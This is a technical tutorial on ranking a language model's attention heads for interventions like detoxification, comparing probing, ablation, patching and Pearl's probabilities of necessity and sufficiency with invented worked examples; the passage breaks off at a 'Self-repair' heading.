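# Ranking attention heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency, compared with probing

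## Attention heads, interventions and probes

Attention heads are small units inside a language model that move information from one position in a text to another. Each layer has several, working in parallel. Researchers can change a model's behavior without retraining it by altering the output of some heads while it runs. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to make models produce less toxic text. Engineers can usually alter only a small share of a model's heads. For example, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, but an engineer can alter only a few dozen, because each head may also contribute to other things the model does, and disturbing many at once risks damaging its fluency. Nobody can try every combination, since there are more than $10^{57}$ ways to choose 30 heads from 1,024. Engineers therefore score each head and alter those with the highest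 scores.

One can score an attention head by what its output reveals about the text or by what happens when someone alters the head. Ranking heads is difficult because these scores measure different properties.

### What a head computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. Every layer adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream, and they break a head's work into three steps. Write $x_j$ for the vector at position $j$. The head multiplies each $x_j$ by a matrix of learned weights to get a shorter "value" vector. It then takes a weighted average of the value vectors at the current position $i$ and all earlier ones. Last, it multiplies that average by a second matrix,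 which brings it back to the width of the residual stream:

$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad z_i = W_O r_i$$

The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. The head computes them separately for each text by comparing a "query" vector from position $i$ with a "key" vector from each position $j$, so it may use information from the previous word in one sentence and from a name twenty words back in another.

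A component's activation is the vector of numbers it outputs on a given input, so the head's activation is its output vector $z_i$. Some methods instead record the shorter vector $r_i$, which often has 64 or 128 numbers. Since $W_O$ is fixed, replacing one vector amounts to replacing the other.

The model then adds the activation to the running sum. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lightly adapted, the vector at a given position after layer $\ell$ is

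$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\sum_{h} z^{(k,h)} + m^{(k)}\Big)$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the token's initial vector, $z^{(k,h)}$ is the activation of head $h$ in layer $k$, and $m^{(k)}$ is the output of that layer's MLP, a block that processes each position separately. The formula leaves out a rescaling step before each block. After the last layer, the model multiplies the sum by a matrix to get a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

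The model adds the heads' outputs together, so one can remove a single head's output from the sum, or replace it with another vector, without directly changing the others. Later layers take the altered sum as input, so their outputs change too. The final change in the logits therefore combines the head's direct effect with the effect of the later layers' responses. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls this the total effect.

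### Ablation, patching, probes and steering

Suppose a model continues "The referee was a complete" with "idiot", and "The referee was a qualified" with "official". An engineer suspects that head 7 in layer 14 is involved in producing the insult. (The example and its numbers are invented.) Three of the engineer's four tools are interventions, which change the head's activation while the model runs so that the engineer can check whether the output changes.

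**Ablation** removes the head's contribution. The engineer runs the first prompt, replaces the head's activation with another value, and checks whether "idiot" has become less likely. The replacement may be a vector of zeros, the head's average activation over a reference set of texts, or its activation on one other text (called resampling). This choice can change the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. If a head adds much the same vector to the sum on nearly every text, zeroing it also removes that constant. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that this can push later components into states outside their normal range even when the head is irrelevant to the task. The output then degrades for reasons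 unrelated to insults. Using the average keeps the constant part. A resampled activation is a vector the model really produces, but it carries information about the other text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes searching for the constant vector that harms the model's performance least.

**Activation patching** copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. The engineer runs the "qualified" prompt and saves the activation of head 7, then runs the "complete" prompt with the saved vector in place of the head's own. The usual score is a difference,

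$$s(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[z \leftarrow \tilde z]})\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$, $\tilde z$ is the copied activation, and $M$ is some number read off the output, such as the logit of "idiot" minus the logit of "official". A large positive score means that the head's original activation was holding the insult up. One can also copy the other way, from the "complete" run into the "qualified" run, and see whether the insult appears. Heimersheim and Nanda treat these as separate tests. The first asks whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour and the second whether it is sufficient to restore it, and a head can pass one and fail the other. Resampled ablation is the first test with another text as the source.

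Patching only detects what differs between the two prompts. When studying how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", one can copy activations from "The Louvre is in" to find the parts of the model that process the landmark, or from an Italian version of the same sentence to find the parts that process the language. In the referee example, both prompts are about a referee, so a head that detects only the topic of sport would score close to zero.

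**A linear probe** changes nothing in the model. The engineer runs a few thousand texts through it, some labelled toxic and some not, records the activation of head 7 on each, and fits a linear classifier with a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$, chosen so that $w \cdot z + b$ is positive for toxic texts and negative for the rest. Accuracy on held-out texts shows how easily one can read toxicity off the head. Ferrando and colleagues and Barez and colleagues agree that it does not show that anything later in the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses that an intervention should then test. They add that a low score is weak evidence too, since a property can be present in a form that the probe misses. The label also often describes the model's input, whereas the engineer cares about its output. A head's activation may reflect abuse in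 the user's message even if the head has no part in making the model abusive.

**Steering** adds a vector to the activation in order to shift the output. Wang and colleagues take the head's average activation on non-toxic texts, subtract its average on toxic ones to get a direction $v$, and apply

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha \, \sigma \, v$$

at every step of generation, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They also try a version in which $v$ depends on the input, built mainly from the labelled examples most similar to it. The weight vector of a probe can serve as a direction as well.

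Engineers usually want to steer the model ultimately, which is a different operation from ablation. Steering adds a vector to the running sum regardless of what the head was doing. So steering at a head might work well even if removing the head changes nothing. It might also work poorly at a head on which the insult depends, if the difference of averages points the wrong way. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful steering vector as a means of control, which does not by itself establish that the model uses that direction in its own computation.

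### Three questions about the same head

Researchers use the four tools to answer more than one kind of question. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, and Joshi and colleagues apply his scheme to the insides of language models. Their main rule is that evidence from one level does not justify a claim at the level above.

The lowest level is observational and concerns whether the head's activations $z$ predict toxic output $Y$, meaning that $P(Y \mid z)$ differs from $P(Y)$. A probe tests this using only recorded activations with labels. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates this level with the everyday question of what a symptom indicates about a disease.

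A probe on an attention head can predict the model's output well even if the head has no effect on that output. For example, suppose a model receives 1,000 prompts, 500 about a bitter election and 500 about cooking, and its continuation is toxic for 400 of the election prompts and 100 of the cooking prompts. If a head registers only the topic, a probe on it can guess "toxic" for every election prompt and "clean" for every cooking prompt and be right 800 times out of 1,000, though the head may play no part in producing the toxic text. The topic is a confounder, a common cause that makes two quantities vary together without either causing the other. Wang and colleagues name topic, meaning and style as confounders shared by all the heads that process a prompt.

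The second level concerns interventions, or what changes when someone changes the head. Pearl's notation marks an intervention with "do", and one compares $P(Y \mid do(z := \tilde z))$ with $P(Y)$. Measuring the effect directly requires runs in which someone has replaced the activation. If the engineer overwrites the topic head with a fixed vector on all 1,000 prompts, its activation no longer varies with the topic. If the number of toxic continuations then stays at 500, the correlation did not predict the effect of removing the head.

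Ablating heads takes more computation than recording their activations. A single run on a prompt records the activations of all 1,024 heads, so 500 prompts need 500 runs. Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that ablating each head separately takes one evaluation per head. For the same 500 prompts, that comes to 512,000 runs on top of the unmodified ones, which makes it tempting to rely on recorded activations alone.

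The third level is counterfactual and concerns whether the model would have produced the insult on this same prompt if the head had been different. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that interventional questions are typically about what an action will do, while counterfactual ones are about an event that has already happened. Perfect data on averages can still leave the counterfactual question unanswered. Suppose 40 prompts in 100 give toxic continuations with the head intact, and 30 do with it ablated. The ablation might have made ten toxic continuations clean and left the others alone, or it might have made 25 toxic ones clean and 15 clean ones toxic. Both cases give the same rates, so distinguishing them requires a record of each prompt under both conditions.

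A language model that always picks the most probable next token is a function from prompt to output, so one can run the same prompt twice, once with an attention head intact and once with it replaced. In medicine, nobody can observe both outcomes, because a patient who took the drug cannot also have not taken it. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reports general agreement that rerunning a deterministic model in this way gives the counterfactual, at least approximately.

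Deployed models usually pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and researchers disagree about how to handle this randomness. A second run may differ from the first only because the random draws differed. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, therefore hold the draws fixed. They represent sampling as adding a random number to each logit and taking the token with the largest total, infer which random numbers could have produced the observed text, and reuse those numbers in the altered model. Beckers objects that this builds in a preference for counterfactual outputs close to the original, which is useful only for some purposes, and holds that one may simply sample again. His argument concerns changed prompts, and he leaves changes inside the model for later work. Someone who only wants to rank heads can avoid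 the dispute by switching off the randomness, but they would then be studying the model in a setting its users may never encounter.

The counterfactual "had the head been different" is still not well defined until one specifies what replaces the head's activation. Replacing it with zeros, an average or a resampled activation may give three different results on the same prompt. Joshi and colleagues, who are more pessimistic than Beckers about verifying counterfactual claims, insist that one state what is held fixed. A result on one prompt also does not apply to another without further assumptions.

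Attention heads can be ranked by observational, interventional or counterfactual quantities. Inference-Time Intervention, the steering method on which Wang and colleagues build, ranks them by probe accuracy, which is observational. Ranking heads by the average effect of ablating or patching them is interventional. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), the chance that a behaviour appears with a head's contribution and disappears without it, is counterfactual. CausalDetox names its ranking score after PNS but computes it from recorded activations, without any intervention.

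If these rankings pick the same heads despite measuring different things, an engineer may as well use the one that takes the least compute. Otherwise, the engineer has to decide which ranking should guide the intervention. Even an ablation score doesn't directly measure the effect of steering, because ablation removes a head's contribution, while steering leaves the head in place and shifts its output.

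## Probability of necessity, of sufficiency, and of both

A court may have to decide whether a drug killed a particular patient. Death rates from a clinical trial do not settle this, because they describe groups, and this patient might have died anyway. In *Probabilities of causation* (1999), Pearl gave mathematical definitions for such questions, with lawsuits and the study of disease in mind. The definitions can be applied to an attention head and an insult once we decide what counts as the cause and the outcome.

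### Definitions

Pearl's definitions use a cause and an outcome that are each either present or absent. The symbol $x$ means that the cause is present and $x'$ that it is absent, and $y$ and $y'$ mean the same for the outcome. A subscript marks a hypothetical, so $y_x$ means that the outcome would occur if someone made the cause present, and $y'_{x'}$ means that it would not occur if someone made the cause absent. For an attention head, $x$ can mean that the head runs intact, $x'$ that its activation has been replaced with a stated alternative such as its average, and $y$ that the model writes a toxic continuation.

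The **probability of necessity** (PN) concerns cases where the cause and the outcome both occurred. It is the chance that the outcome would have been absent without the cause:

$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$$

The **probability of sufficiency** (PS) concerns cases where both were absent. It is the chance that adding the cause would have produced the outcome:

$$PS = P(y_x \mid x', y')$$

The **probability of necessity and sufficiency** (PNS) covers all cases. It is the chance that the outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it:

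$$PNS = P(y_x,\ y'_{x'})$$

PN and PS can differ widely. In *Sufficient Causes*, Pearl (2019) gives the example of a fire that breaks out when someone strikes a match in a room containing oxygen. Both the match and the oxygen are necessary for the fire, so each has a PN of 1. PS for the match is the probability that the room contains oxygen, which is close to 1, while PS for the oxygen is the probability that someone is striking a match, which is tiny. Some attention heads may be like the oxygen. If a model cannot write a coherent sentence without a certain head, replacing that head removes every insult along with all other coherent text, so the head's PN for insults is 1. Its PS is only the rate at which the intact model writes insults.

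For a worked example, suppose an engineer runs 100 prompts through a model twice, once with a head intact and once with its activation replaced, and records whether each continuation is toxic. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Toxic with head replaced | Clean with head replaced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxic with head intact** | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| **Clean with head intact** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

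On 30 of the 100 prompts, the continuation is toxic with the head intact and clean with it replaced, so PNS is 0.30. With the head intact, 70 continuations are toxic, and replacing the head makes 30 of them clean, so PN is 30/70, or about 0.43. With the head replaced, 50 continuations are clean, and restoring the head makes 30 of them toxic, so PS is 30/50, or 0.60. The head's average effect is the difference between the two toxicity rates, 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20.

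Pearl proved an identity that connects the three probabilities:

$$PNS = P(x,y)\cdot PN + P(x',y')\cdot PS$$

The identity holds because the cases in which the outcome would occur with the cause but not without it fall into two groups. In the first, the cause is present and the outcome has occurred, and these make up a share $P(x,y)\cdot PN$ of all cases. In the second, the cause is absent and the outcome has not occurred, and these make up $P(x',y')\cdot PS$. In the example, 70 of the engineer's 200 runs had the head intact and the text toxic, and 50 had the head replaced and the text clean. The identity gives 0.35 × 30/70 + 0.25 × 30/50 = 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, as expected.

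When the presence of the cause has nothing to do with how a case would respond to it, as when the engineer runs every prompt both ways, Pearl also shows that

$$PN = \frac{PNS}{P(y_x)}, \qquad PS = \frac{PNS}{P(y'_{x'})}$$

Ranking heads by PN or by PNS gives the same order, because $P(y_x)$ is the toxicity rate of the unmodified model and so is the same for every head. Ranking by PS may give a different order, because $P(y'_{x'})$ depends on the head.

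Ranking heads by average effect can also give a different order from ranking them by PNS. Consider another head whose replacement cleans up 25 toxic continuations and makes no clean ones toxic. Its average effect and its PNS are both 0.25. The first head has a lower average effect, 0.20, but a higher PNS, 0.30, because PNS does not count the 10 prompts on which replacing that head created an insult. An engineer who wants less toxic text overall would have reason to report the average effect next to PNS, because it includes those 10 prompts.

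### Why separate groups give only a range

Researchers cannot fill in the inner cells of such a table from a medical trial. PNS depends on two events that nobody can observe together, because each patient either takes the drug or does not. Researchers therefore learn only the totals (70% of one group had the outcome and 50% of the other did). *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) gives this as the reason that research on these probabilities has concentrated on bounds.

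The bounds follow from simple bookkeeping. Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation*, sort individuals into four types by how they would respond. Let $a$ be the share who would have the outcome only with the cause, $b$ the share who would have it either way, $c$ the share who would have it only without the cause, and $d$ the share who would never have it. PNS is $a$. The trial reveals two sums:

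$$P(y_x) = a + b, \qquad P(y_{x'}) = b + c$$

Subtracting one from the other removes $b$ and leaves $a - c = P(y_x) - P(y_{x'})$. Since $c$ cannot be negative, $a$ is at least as large as this difference. It also cannot exceed $a + b$, which is $P(y_x)$, or $a + d$, which is $P(y'_{x'})$. Hence

$$\max\big(0,\ P(y_x) - P(y_{x'})\big) \le PNS \le \min\big(P(y_x),\ P(y'_{x'})\big)$$

For the 100 prompts, we can tell from the totals alone only that PNS is between 0.20 and 0.50, because PNS equals $c + 0.20$ and $c$ could be anything from 0 to 0.30.

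A larger trial would estimate the two rates more precisely, but it would not narrow this range. Pearl shows this with a bet on a fair coin. The player wins if the bet matches the coin, so either bet wins half the time. Betting heads is necessary and sufficient for winning whenever the coin lands heads, so PNS is 1/2. Now suppose the bookmaker ignores the bet and pays out whenever the coin lands heads. Either bet still wins half the time, but PNS is 0 because the bet never affects whether the player wins. The two games give identical experimental results, so telling them apart requires knowing how the payouts work.

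Splitting the prompts by something known before the head is replaced, such as their topic, can narrow the bounds on PNS. Suppose that 50 of the 100 prompts concern an election, and that 45 of these give toxic text with the head intact and 15 with it replaced. The other 50 concern cooking, and 25 of these give toxic text with the head intact and 35 with it replaced. The bounds are 30 and 35 prompts for the election group, and 0 and 15 for the cooking group. Added together, they put PNS between 0.30 and 0.50, which raises the lower bound from 0.20 without any new runs.

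The range narrows to a single number under **monotonicity**, the assumption that removing the cause never produces the outcome ($c = 0$ in the notation above). Then $a - c = a$, so PNS equals the difference between the two rates, which is the lower bound when the difference is positive. Epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention" because it means that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone.

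Pearl applies the monotonicity assumption to data on childhood leukemia in southern Utah, downwind of nuclear tests. There were 30 deaths among 69,160 children with high exposure to fallout and 16 among 59,026 with low exposure. If exposure never prevented a death, and no other factor made the groups differ, PNS is about 0.00016 and PN is about 0.375. The chance that a randomly chosen child would die if exposed and survive if not is therefore very small, but an exposed child who died had a 37.5% chance of surviving without the exposure. Pearl cites an objection from the statisticians James Robins and Sander Greenland that radiation may have helped some children, since doctors use it to treat cancer. The data cannot in general confirm monotonicity, so the assumption needs outside justification.

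Monotonicity is hard to justify for an attention head, because the head's output feeds into every later layer and the same vector may favor an insult in one text and a polite word in another. In the example, replacing the head created 10 insults, so an engineer who assumed monotonicity and reported the difference in rates would put PNS at 0.20 when it is 0.30.

### What observational data add

Sometimes researchers have records of people who chose for themselves whether to take a drug, as well as a trial that assigned it. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out the best possible bounds from the combination:

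$$\max(0,\ p-q,\ r-q,\ p-r)\ \le\ PNS\ \le\ \min(p,\ 1-q,\ m,\ 1-m+p-q)$$

Here $p = P(y_x)$ and $q = P(y_{x'})$ are the outcome rates in the trial with and without the cause. The records give $r = P(y)$, the overall rate of the outcome, and $m = P(x,y) + P(x',y')$, the share of people for whom the cause and the outcome were both present or both absent. The bounds hold without any assumption about how the cause works.

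Adding observational records to trial data can narrow the bounds on PNS considerably. In an invented vaccine example from Li and Pearl, 53% of people assigned the vaccine escaped infection, against 48% of those assigned no vaccine. From the trial alone, PNS could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.52. Adding records of people who chose whether to be vaccinated narrows the range to between 0.33 and 0.41. In another of their examples, where a discount changes how many customers buy a car, they calculate that records would raise the lower bound by only 0.01 on average, so collecting them would hardly be worthwhile.

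Tian and Pearl's example concerns the court case. In the trial, 16 of 1,000 patients assigned the drug died, and 14 of 1,000 assigned no drug. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 people who chose the drug died, and 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. Together, these figures show that the drug killed the patient in the lawsuit, although the trial alone makes it look nearly harmless. The 28 deaths among avoiders are 1.4% of all 2,000 people in the records, and the trial shows that 1.4% of everyone would die without the drug. The avoiders account for all of those deaths, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and PN is 1. The usual calculation from the trial's death rates gives 0.125. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that they contrived the numbers, but the example shows how much people's own choices can add to what we know about individuals.

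If the cause $x$ is "the head is intact", then $P(x) = 1$ and $P(y) = P(y_x)$, because an attention head is always intact in ordinary use. With these values, the extra terms in the formulas either repeat the experimental bounds or drop out. Logs of the unmodified model's behavior therefore add nothing to an ablation experiment in this case.

An engineer might instead define the cause by what the head does in ordinary use, for example by whether its activation is high or low. That quantity varies from prompt to prompt, so recorded activations do carry information about it. They carry little about PNS, though. Without any intervention, Tian and Pearl's bounds are

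$$0 \le PNS \le P(x,y) + P(x',y')$$

In the earlier example, the head registers only a prompt's topic, and 400 of 500 election prompts and 100 of 500 cooking prompts lead to toxic text. Let $x$ mean that the head registers an election. The records are consistent with any PNS from 0 to 0.80. If the engineer assumes monotonicity and no confounding, the formula becomes $P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')$, which is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. If the model doesn't use the head when it writes the continuation, the true PNS is 0, and the estimate of 0.60 is due entirely to the assumption of no confounding.

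### Counting both outcomes

An engineer can fill in the whole table for a deterministic language model, because rerunning a prompt with the head replaced shows the outcome that would go unobserved in a medical trial. Pearl (in the article on matches and oxygen) accepts inferring counterfactuals from interventions when the outcome is a deterministic function of the action, but warns against it when results are averages over a population or over unmeasured factors. Here the cases differ only in their prompts, so there are no unmeasured factors.

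The result is a **counted PNS**. Let $Y_i(x)$ be 1 if prompt $i$ leads to toxic text with the head intact and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_i(x')$ be the same for the run with the head replaced. Then

$$\widehat{PNS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i(x)\,\big(1 - Y_i(x')\big)$$

This calculation doesn't need bounds or an assumption of monotonicity. On the same prompts, it takes no more runs than measuring the average effect, but the engineer has to keep a record for each prompt instead of two totals. Anyone who has ablated a head on a fixed set of prompts and saved the outputs can do it afterwards.

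The count is exact for the prompts in the set and the chosen replacement, but it is an estimate for anything wider. If the 100 prompts are a random sample, a PNS of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.046, so the PNS over all such prompts could plausibly lie between 0.21 and 0.39. Two heads that score 0.30 and 0.27 on 100 prompts may well be ranked in the wrong order.

The model must also be deterministic in practice. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, which found that models served over the internet often give different answers to the same prompt, mainly because the number of requests a server processes together varies with the load. An engineer can check for this by running the intact model twice on the same prompts and counting how many continuations change from toxic to clean. If the count is not zero, some of the measured PNS is noise.

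### When the model samples its words

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) cites evidence that language models perform worse without random sampling, which is a reason to study them with it. With sampling, the counted PNS depends on how the two runs share their random draws.

Suppose that on one prompt the model writes an insult with probability 0.7 when the head is intact and 0.5 when it is replaced. If the engineer draws fresh random numbers for each run, the probability that only the intact run contains an insult is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If both runs instead share one random number $u$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the model writes an insult when $u$ is below the relevant probability, then only the intact run contains an insult when $u$ falls between 0.5 and 0.7, so the probability is 0.20. If one run uses $u$ and the other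 uses $1 - u$, it is 0.50. The intact model writes insults 70% of the time and the altered model 50% of the time in all three cases. The possible values run from 0.20 to 0.50, the same bounds that a trial on separate groups would give.

Pearl concluded in 1999 that a model does not determine the probabilities of causation if it specifies only the probability of each outcome for each individual. Ravfogel and colleagues make the same point about text. A language model fixes the probability of each next token, but not how the sampler uses those probabilities to choose one. Two samplers can therefore produce the same distribution under every intervention but different counterfactuals.

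Fresh draws have a serious drawback for ranking heads because they can give a positive score to a head that has no effect. Suppose the model writes an insult on half of its runs, whether or not such a head is intact. Because fresh draws are independent, a quarter of the pairs will have an insult in the intact run and none in the other, so the head will score 0.25. With shared draws it will score 0. An engineer who prefers fresh draws can at least measure this baseline by comparing the intact model with itself.

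Tian and Wu (2024), in *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation*, study replacing monotonicity with the assumption that the two potential outcomes are independent given the relevant facts about the individual. This assumption is bold in medicine, but for a model that samples separately in each run, it holds by design given the prompt. The engineer can therefore estimate each prompt's two insult rates from repeated runs, multiply the first by one minus the second, and average over prompts.

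Researchers share draws across a whole text with the Gumbel method, which adds random numbers to the logits. Ravfogel and colleagues infer those numbers from finished text, while Chatzi and colleagues build a sampler that can replay them. They save the state of the random number generator at each step, which takes far less memory than saving a number for every token in the vocabulary. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) records and replays the numbers in a similar way to generate alternative versions of student writing.

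Chatzi and colleagues explain that this method favors the original text because the replay switches from the original token to another only if the other's probability has risen by a larger factor. If the model chose "A" when the two tokens' probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, and an intervention changes them to 0.7 and 0.3, the replay gives "A" again. With only two possible tokens, this rule yields the lowest of the three answers above, 0.20. The rule can fail when the sampler first discards unlikely tokens, as is common.

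Shared draws also make the effects of an intervention easier to see, because different random draws cannot explain a change in the text. Ravfogel and colleagues used them to test steering and other edits, and found that edits aimed at one property, such as gender, also altered completions unrelated to it. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) used shared randomness to compare whole models, and reached the same conclusions on benchmark datasets with up to 75% fewer samples. However, when a judge compared pairs of responses directly, sharing randomness changed the models' win rates. Sharing draws only reduces the noise in a benchmark average, which depends on each model separately, but it changes the true value of a win rate, which depends on how the responses are paired, as PNS does. A PNS counted from sampled text is therefore of little use without a description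 of how the runs shared their randomness.

### Graded outcomes

PNS requires a binary outcome. Toxicity classifiers usually return a score, such as a number from 0 to 1, and many patching experiments measure a difference between logits, so the engineer has to pick a threshold.

The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. Suppose that replacing head A lowers the toxicity score from 0.52 to 0.48 on 30 of 100 prompts, and that replacing head B lowers it from 0.95 to 0.55 on the same 30. Neither replacement changes the score on the other 70. With a threshold of 0.50, head A has a PNS of 0.30 and head B has a PNS of 0. With a threshold of 0.60, these values are swapped. The average effect, which needs no threshold, is ten times as large for head B.

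In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) defend thresholds by arguing that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Someone refused a loan, for example, cares more about why their credit score is below 700 than why it is exactly 612. This defense works when the threshold itself matters, as when a company blocks every message above a certain toxicity score. When the threshold is arbitrary, it would be safer to report PNS at several thresholds and check whether the ranking of the heads changes. Xie and Li extend PNS to causes and outcomes with any finite number of values and derive bounds for it, and Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan adapt it to continuous representations.

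### Other quantities with the same names

Watson and colleagues also use the names "probability of sufficiency" and "probability of necessity", but they define them differently. Their paper concerns methods for explaining a model's predictions, mostly in terms of features of its input. Let $f(z)$ be the model's prediction on a case $z$, and let $c(z) = 1$ mean that the case has some property, such as a certain word in an email. They define

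$$PS(c,y) = P\big(f(z) = y \mid c(z) = 1\big), \qquad PN(c,y) = P\big(c(z) = 1 \mid f(z) = y\big)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are both conditional frequencies, and Watson and colleagues compare them to the recall and precision of a classifier. If one used the property to predict the outcome, their PS would be the precision, or the share of positive predictions that were correct, and their PN would be the recall, or the share of actual positives that were correctly predicted.

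These definitions give different numbers from Pearl's when applied to the 200 runs in the worked example, with "the head is intact" as the property. The text is toxic in 70 of the 100 intact runs, so PS is 0.70 instead of 0.60. Of the 120 toxic texts, 70 come from intact runs, so PN is 0.58 instead of 0.43.

Watson and colleagues show that their framework can reproduce Pearl's quantities if the set of cases is built from the right counterfactuals. Pearl's PN is then the probability that the cause's absence is sufficient for the outcome's absence, and their own PN has no counterpart in his scheme. They also reject Galhotra and colleagues' claim that non-causal uses of "necessary" and "sufficient" are "incorrect and misleading", since people do use the words in purely logical and statistical senses.

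"Necessity" and "sufficiency" can have a causal or a purely statistical sense, and an engineer choosing heads needs to know which one a score has. Whether conditional frequencies are evidence about causes depends on where the cases come from. In the worked example, the engineer set the head's state in every run. When the activations are only recorded, nobody sets the head's state, and the head that registers only the topic of a prompt would have a PS of 0.80 and a PN of 0.80 for toxic text under these definitions, even if replacing it never changed a word.

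## Necessity and sufficiency when heads share the work

A head's PNS compares two runs in which every other head works normally, so the score can change if the other heads change. Two heads that contribute identically to an insult may both score 0 or both score 1, depending on how the model combines them.

### Either head or both

Suppose only two heads, A and B, affect whether a model writes an insult on some prompt. Either head alone may be enough to produce the insult (an OR relation), or the insult may require both (an AND relation).

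| Head A | Head B | Insult in the OR model | Insult in the AND model |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | yes | yes |
| removed | intact | yes | no |
| intact | removed | yes | no |
| removed | removed | no | no |

In the OR model, removing either A or B changes nothing because the other head still produces the insult, so each has a PNS of 0, even though removing both stops the insult. In the AND model, removing either head stops the insult, so each has a PNS of 1. But if the engineer removes both and then restores one, the insult does not come back. A ranking by PNS would put the AND heads at the top and the OR heads at the bottom, level with heads that do nothing.

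One might try to fix this by measuring A's effect both with B intact and with B removed, and taking the average. In the OR model the two effects are 0 and 1, and in the AND model they are 1 and 0. The average is therefore 1/2 for each head in both models. (With two heads this is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players who earned it together.) The OR heads no longer look idle, but the average can't tell an engineer whether removing A alone would stop the insult. For that, the engineer has to keep the two effects separate. Writing $Y(a,b)$ for the outcome, with 1 for an intact head or an insult and 0 otherwise, the difference between them is

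$$I = \big[Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)\big] - \big[Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)\big]$$

This interaction is −1 in the OR model and +1 in the AND model. It is 0 when the effects of the two heads are additive.

Two heads whose effects add up can still behave like an OR or an AND pair when the outcome is yes or no. Suppose heads A and B each add 1 point to the logit of "idiot". On a prompt where "official" starts half a point ahead, either head is enough to make "idiot" the more probable word. On a prompt where "official" starts 1.5 points ahead, it takes both heads. Each head adds the same amount on both prompts, but removing one changes the more probable word only on the second.

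### Three tests that papers call sufficiency

Researchers call a head or a set of heads "sufficient" on the basis of three different experiments.

One way to test sufficiency is to switch a head back on in an otherwise intact model. The engineer takes the prompts on which the model writes no insult with head A removed, restores A, and counts the insults that appear. This measures Pearl's probability of sufficiency (PS), with "head A is intact" as the cause. Head A passes in the AND model. In the OR model its PS is undefined, because removing A never prevents the insult, so there are no prompts to test.

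Another test is to copy A's activation from a run that produces the insult into a run on a different prompt that does not. If both heads are inactive on the second prompt, the copied activation produces the insult in the OR model but not in the AND model, because B is still inactive. So in the AND model, head A passes the switching-on test but fails this one.

The last is to keep only a chosen set of components and ablate everything else. Researchers use this to check a proposed circuit, a set of components they think carries out a task, and they call the circuit faithful if the behaviour survives. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend running this check on a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to respond to. A passes alone in the OR model, but in the AND model A and B must both be kept.

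Switching a head on is the closest to Pearl's PS, because the prompt stays the same and the rest of the model works as usual. Copying an activation into another prompt can also be described as a PS, but then the cause is "head A carries this particular activation" and the cases are other prompts. Keeping only a set of heads changes the background most, because almost nothing else in the model still works.

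Copying and keeping-only agree in the two-head models, but they can disagree when one component feeds another. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Copying the neuron's activation into a run on random words restores "Prize", because that activation already reflects what the head supplied. If the engineer keeps only the neuron and corrupts everything before it, "Nobel" never reaches the neuron and the model no longer predicts "Prize". A set can also pass the keeping-only test and fail the copying test. For example, the other prompt might activate a head that suppresses insults, and the copied activations might be too weak to overcome it.

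A set that passes the keeping-only test may still be unnecessary. In the OR model, a circuit that contains A and omits B is faithful, but the model still produces the insult when that circuit is removed. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, work out that a faithful circuit needs only one connection from each OR group, while a circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour needs all of them. In a small experiment, they searched for and removed the circuits behind a model's harmful responses. The model's accuracy at reproducing those responses was still 29% and 31% after they removed circuits found by two standard search methods, and 13% when they used a search designed to find whole OR groups.

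### Self-repair

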